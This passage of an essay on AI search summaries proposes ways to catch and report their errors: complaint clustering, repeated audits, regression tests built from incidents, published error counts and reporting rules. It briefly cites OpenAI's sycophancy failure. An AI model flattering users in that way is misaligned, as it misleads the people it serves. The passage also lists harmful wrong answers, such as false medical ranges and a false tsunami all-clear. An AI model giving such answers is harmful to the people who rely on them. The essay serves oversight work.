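Emergency agencies don't have time to check chatbots during a disaster. It would be better if the company's software compared each answer about a tsunami warning with the official messages before showing it. If the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center still had a warning in force for Hawaii, the software would block an answer that said it had been cancelled. The software would also need the user's location, because a warning can apply to one coast and not another.

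User feedback works best when people already know the answer, as they did with the year. Google may have received a cluster of complaints about that error in March 2025 and overlooked it, but nobody outside the company knows. Too few people would have made the rocks query to produce a cluster. If 500 people a year made the search, about 19 would have done so in the first two weeks. If 1% of those complained, Google could expect 0.2 complaints.

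The Yellow Card method could find smaller clusters than a simple count could. Suppose Google receives 100,000 complaints about health summaries in a month, and 2% object that the figures don't apply to them. Of the 200 complaints about liver tests, 60, or 30%, make this objection. That is 15 times the overall rate, so a person should look at those complaints. They would probably come from doctors, nurses and charity staff, because most patients wouldn't know enough to complain. For dangerous subjects, a search company could copy the regulator's rule for newly monitored medicines and have someone read every report.

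People notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. These were production incidents, which are probably easier for software to detect than a plausible wrong answer. The share that only people notice may well be higher in search.

Audits don't depend on someone happening to notice an error, but they can be slow. If auditors run a query every *T* days and the error appears in a share *p* of runs, they will find it after *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) days on average. A monthly check would find an error that appears every time after about 15 days, but an error that appears one time in ten would take about 285 days. If the auditors ran the query ten times at each check, they would have a 65% chance of catching that error each month, and the average delay would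 fall to about 31 days.

Auditors still have to choose the right questions. A list from the liver charity would have included a question about the normal range, and any sensible list would include one about the date. But lists are unlikely to include questions about the Munich publisher or Daejon Love, and a monthly audit would almost certainly miss a tsunami warning that lasted less than a day.

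### From a report to a regression test

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that companies should use reports of real failures to improve their pre-release tests. To turn the liver answer into a test, engineers would first have to decide what counts as a pass. A reasonable rule is that Google must either show no summary or show one that mentions that limits depend on sex, age and laboratory, even if the summary links to a reputable hospital.

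They should also withhold some rewordings, such as "is an ALT of 45 high for a woman", from the colleagues who make the repair, so that blocking a few phrases isn't enough to pass.

Saving the pages the model read when it gave the bad answer would also help. Engineers could then run each test twice on a new version, once with the saved pages and once with the live web. If the new version fails with the saved pages, the model still misreads them. If it passes with the saved pages but fails with the live web, the likely cause is a change in what the system retrieves. Without the saved pages, a faulty model could appear to have improved just because a charity updated its website.

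The right answer to some questions, such as today's date, changes over time. A test for tsunami alerts could replay old official messages in order and check that the AI's answer changes from "in force" to "cancelled" at the right moment.

### What published counts could reveal

A single complaint seldom shows whether an error is part of a pattern. Wolf River Electric, the Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor all complained that Google's AI had accused them of something that concerned someone else. These cases would justify a test with pairs of similar names and businesses, although Wolf River's claim is still an allegation and three cases don't prove a common fault. Outsiders could connect the cases only by comparing court cases from two countries.

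If Google had published quarterly counts of errors by cause, mistaken identity might have stood out earlier. Other useful categories would be satire, unlabelled jokes, outdated pages, figures that apply to only some people, and false claims repeated from articles that debunk them. The second glue answer and Germain's hot dog title may both belong in the last category, though one concerned pizza and the other a journalist.

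For each cause, the counts would need to include at least the number of complaints, distinct errors and times shown. Suppose 5,000 people complain about one glue answer that Google showed 20,000 times, while two people complain about a liver answer that it showed 200,000 times. Ranking by complaints would make glue the bigger problem, even though Google showed the liver answer ten times as often. Whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Publishing all three numbers would avoid having to choose one way of counting.

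Even then, a rise in complaints could mean that the summaries had got worse or just that a newspaper had told people how to complain. The counts could help narrow the search for a cause, but they would not be an error rate.

Companies may object that the counts would reveal commercial secrets or make the most honest company look the worst. The risk to secrets seems manageable, because a company can report that satire caused 40 errors without explaining how it ranks pages. NASA publishes its records without names, and OpenAI explained its sycophancy failure without publishing its test scores. The risk to honest companies is more serious, because a company that searches hard for errors will find more of them, and voluntary counts would make those that don't search look better. Regulators could require all large search companies to use the same categories and let outside auditors check a sample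 of the complaints.

### Which errors deserve a report

Filing a government report on every wrong summary would be wasteful, since an error such as a wrong film date needs only a correction. Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first, with voluntary reports for the rest, because vague or broad rules tend to produce many poor reports.

But if "severe" means a confirmed injury, the rule will miss the liver tests and the false tsunami all-clear. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to banking and aviation, which already have ways to deal with events before harm occurs. In search, the rule could depend on the kind of answer rather than its consequences. A company might have to report within hours if it told people that an official emergency warning had ended when it was still in force. It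 might have two weeks to report medical advice that a recognised charity had shown to be dangerous. Ordinary errors would appear only in the quarterly counts.

A reporting rule would need careful wording, because companies can use exceptions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data. Companies then also left out thefts in which the encryption key was stolen. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A search company might ask for a similar exception for summaries that link to reputable sources, which would probably have exempted the liver answer from reporting.
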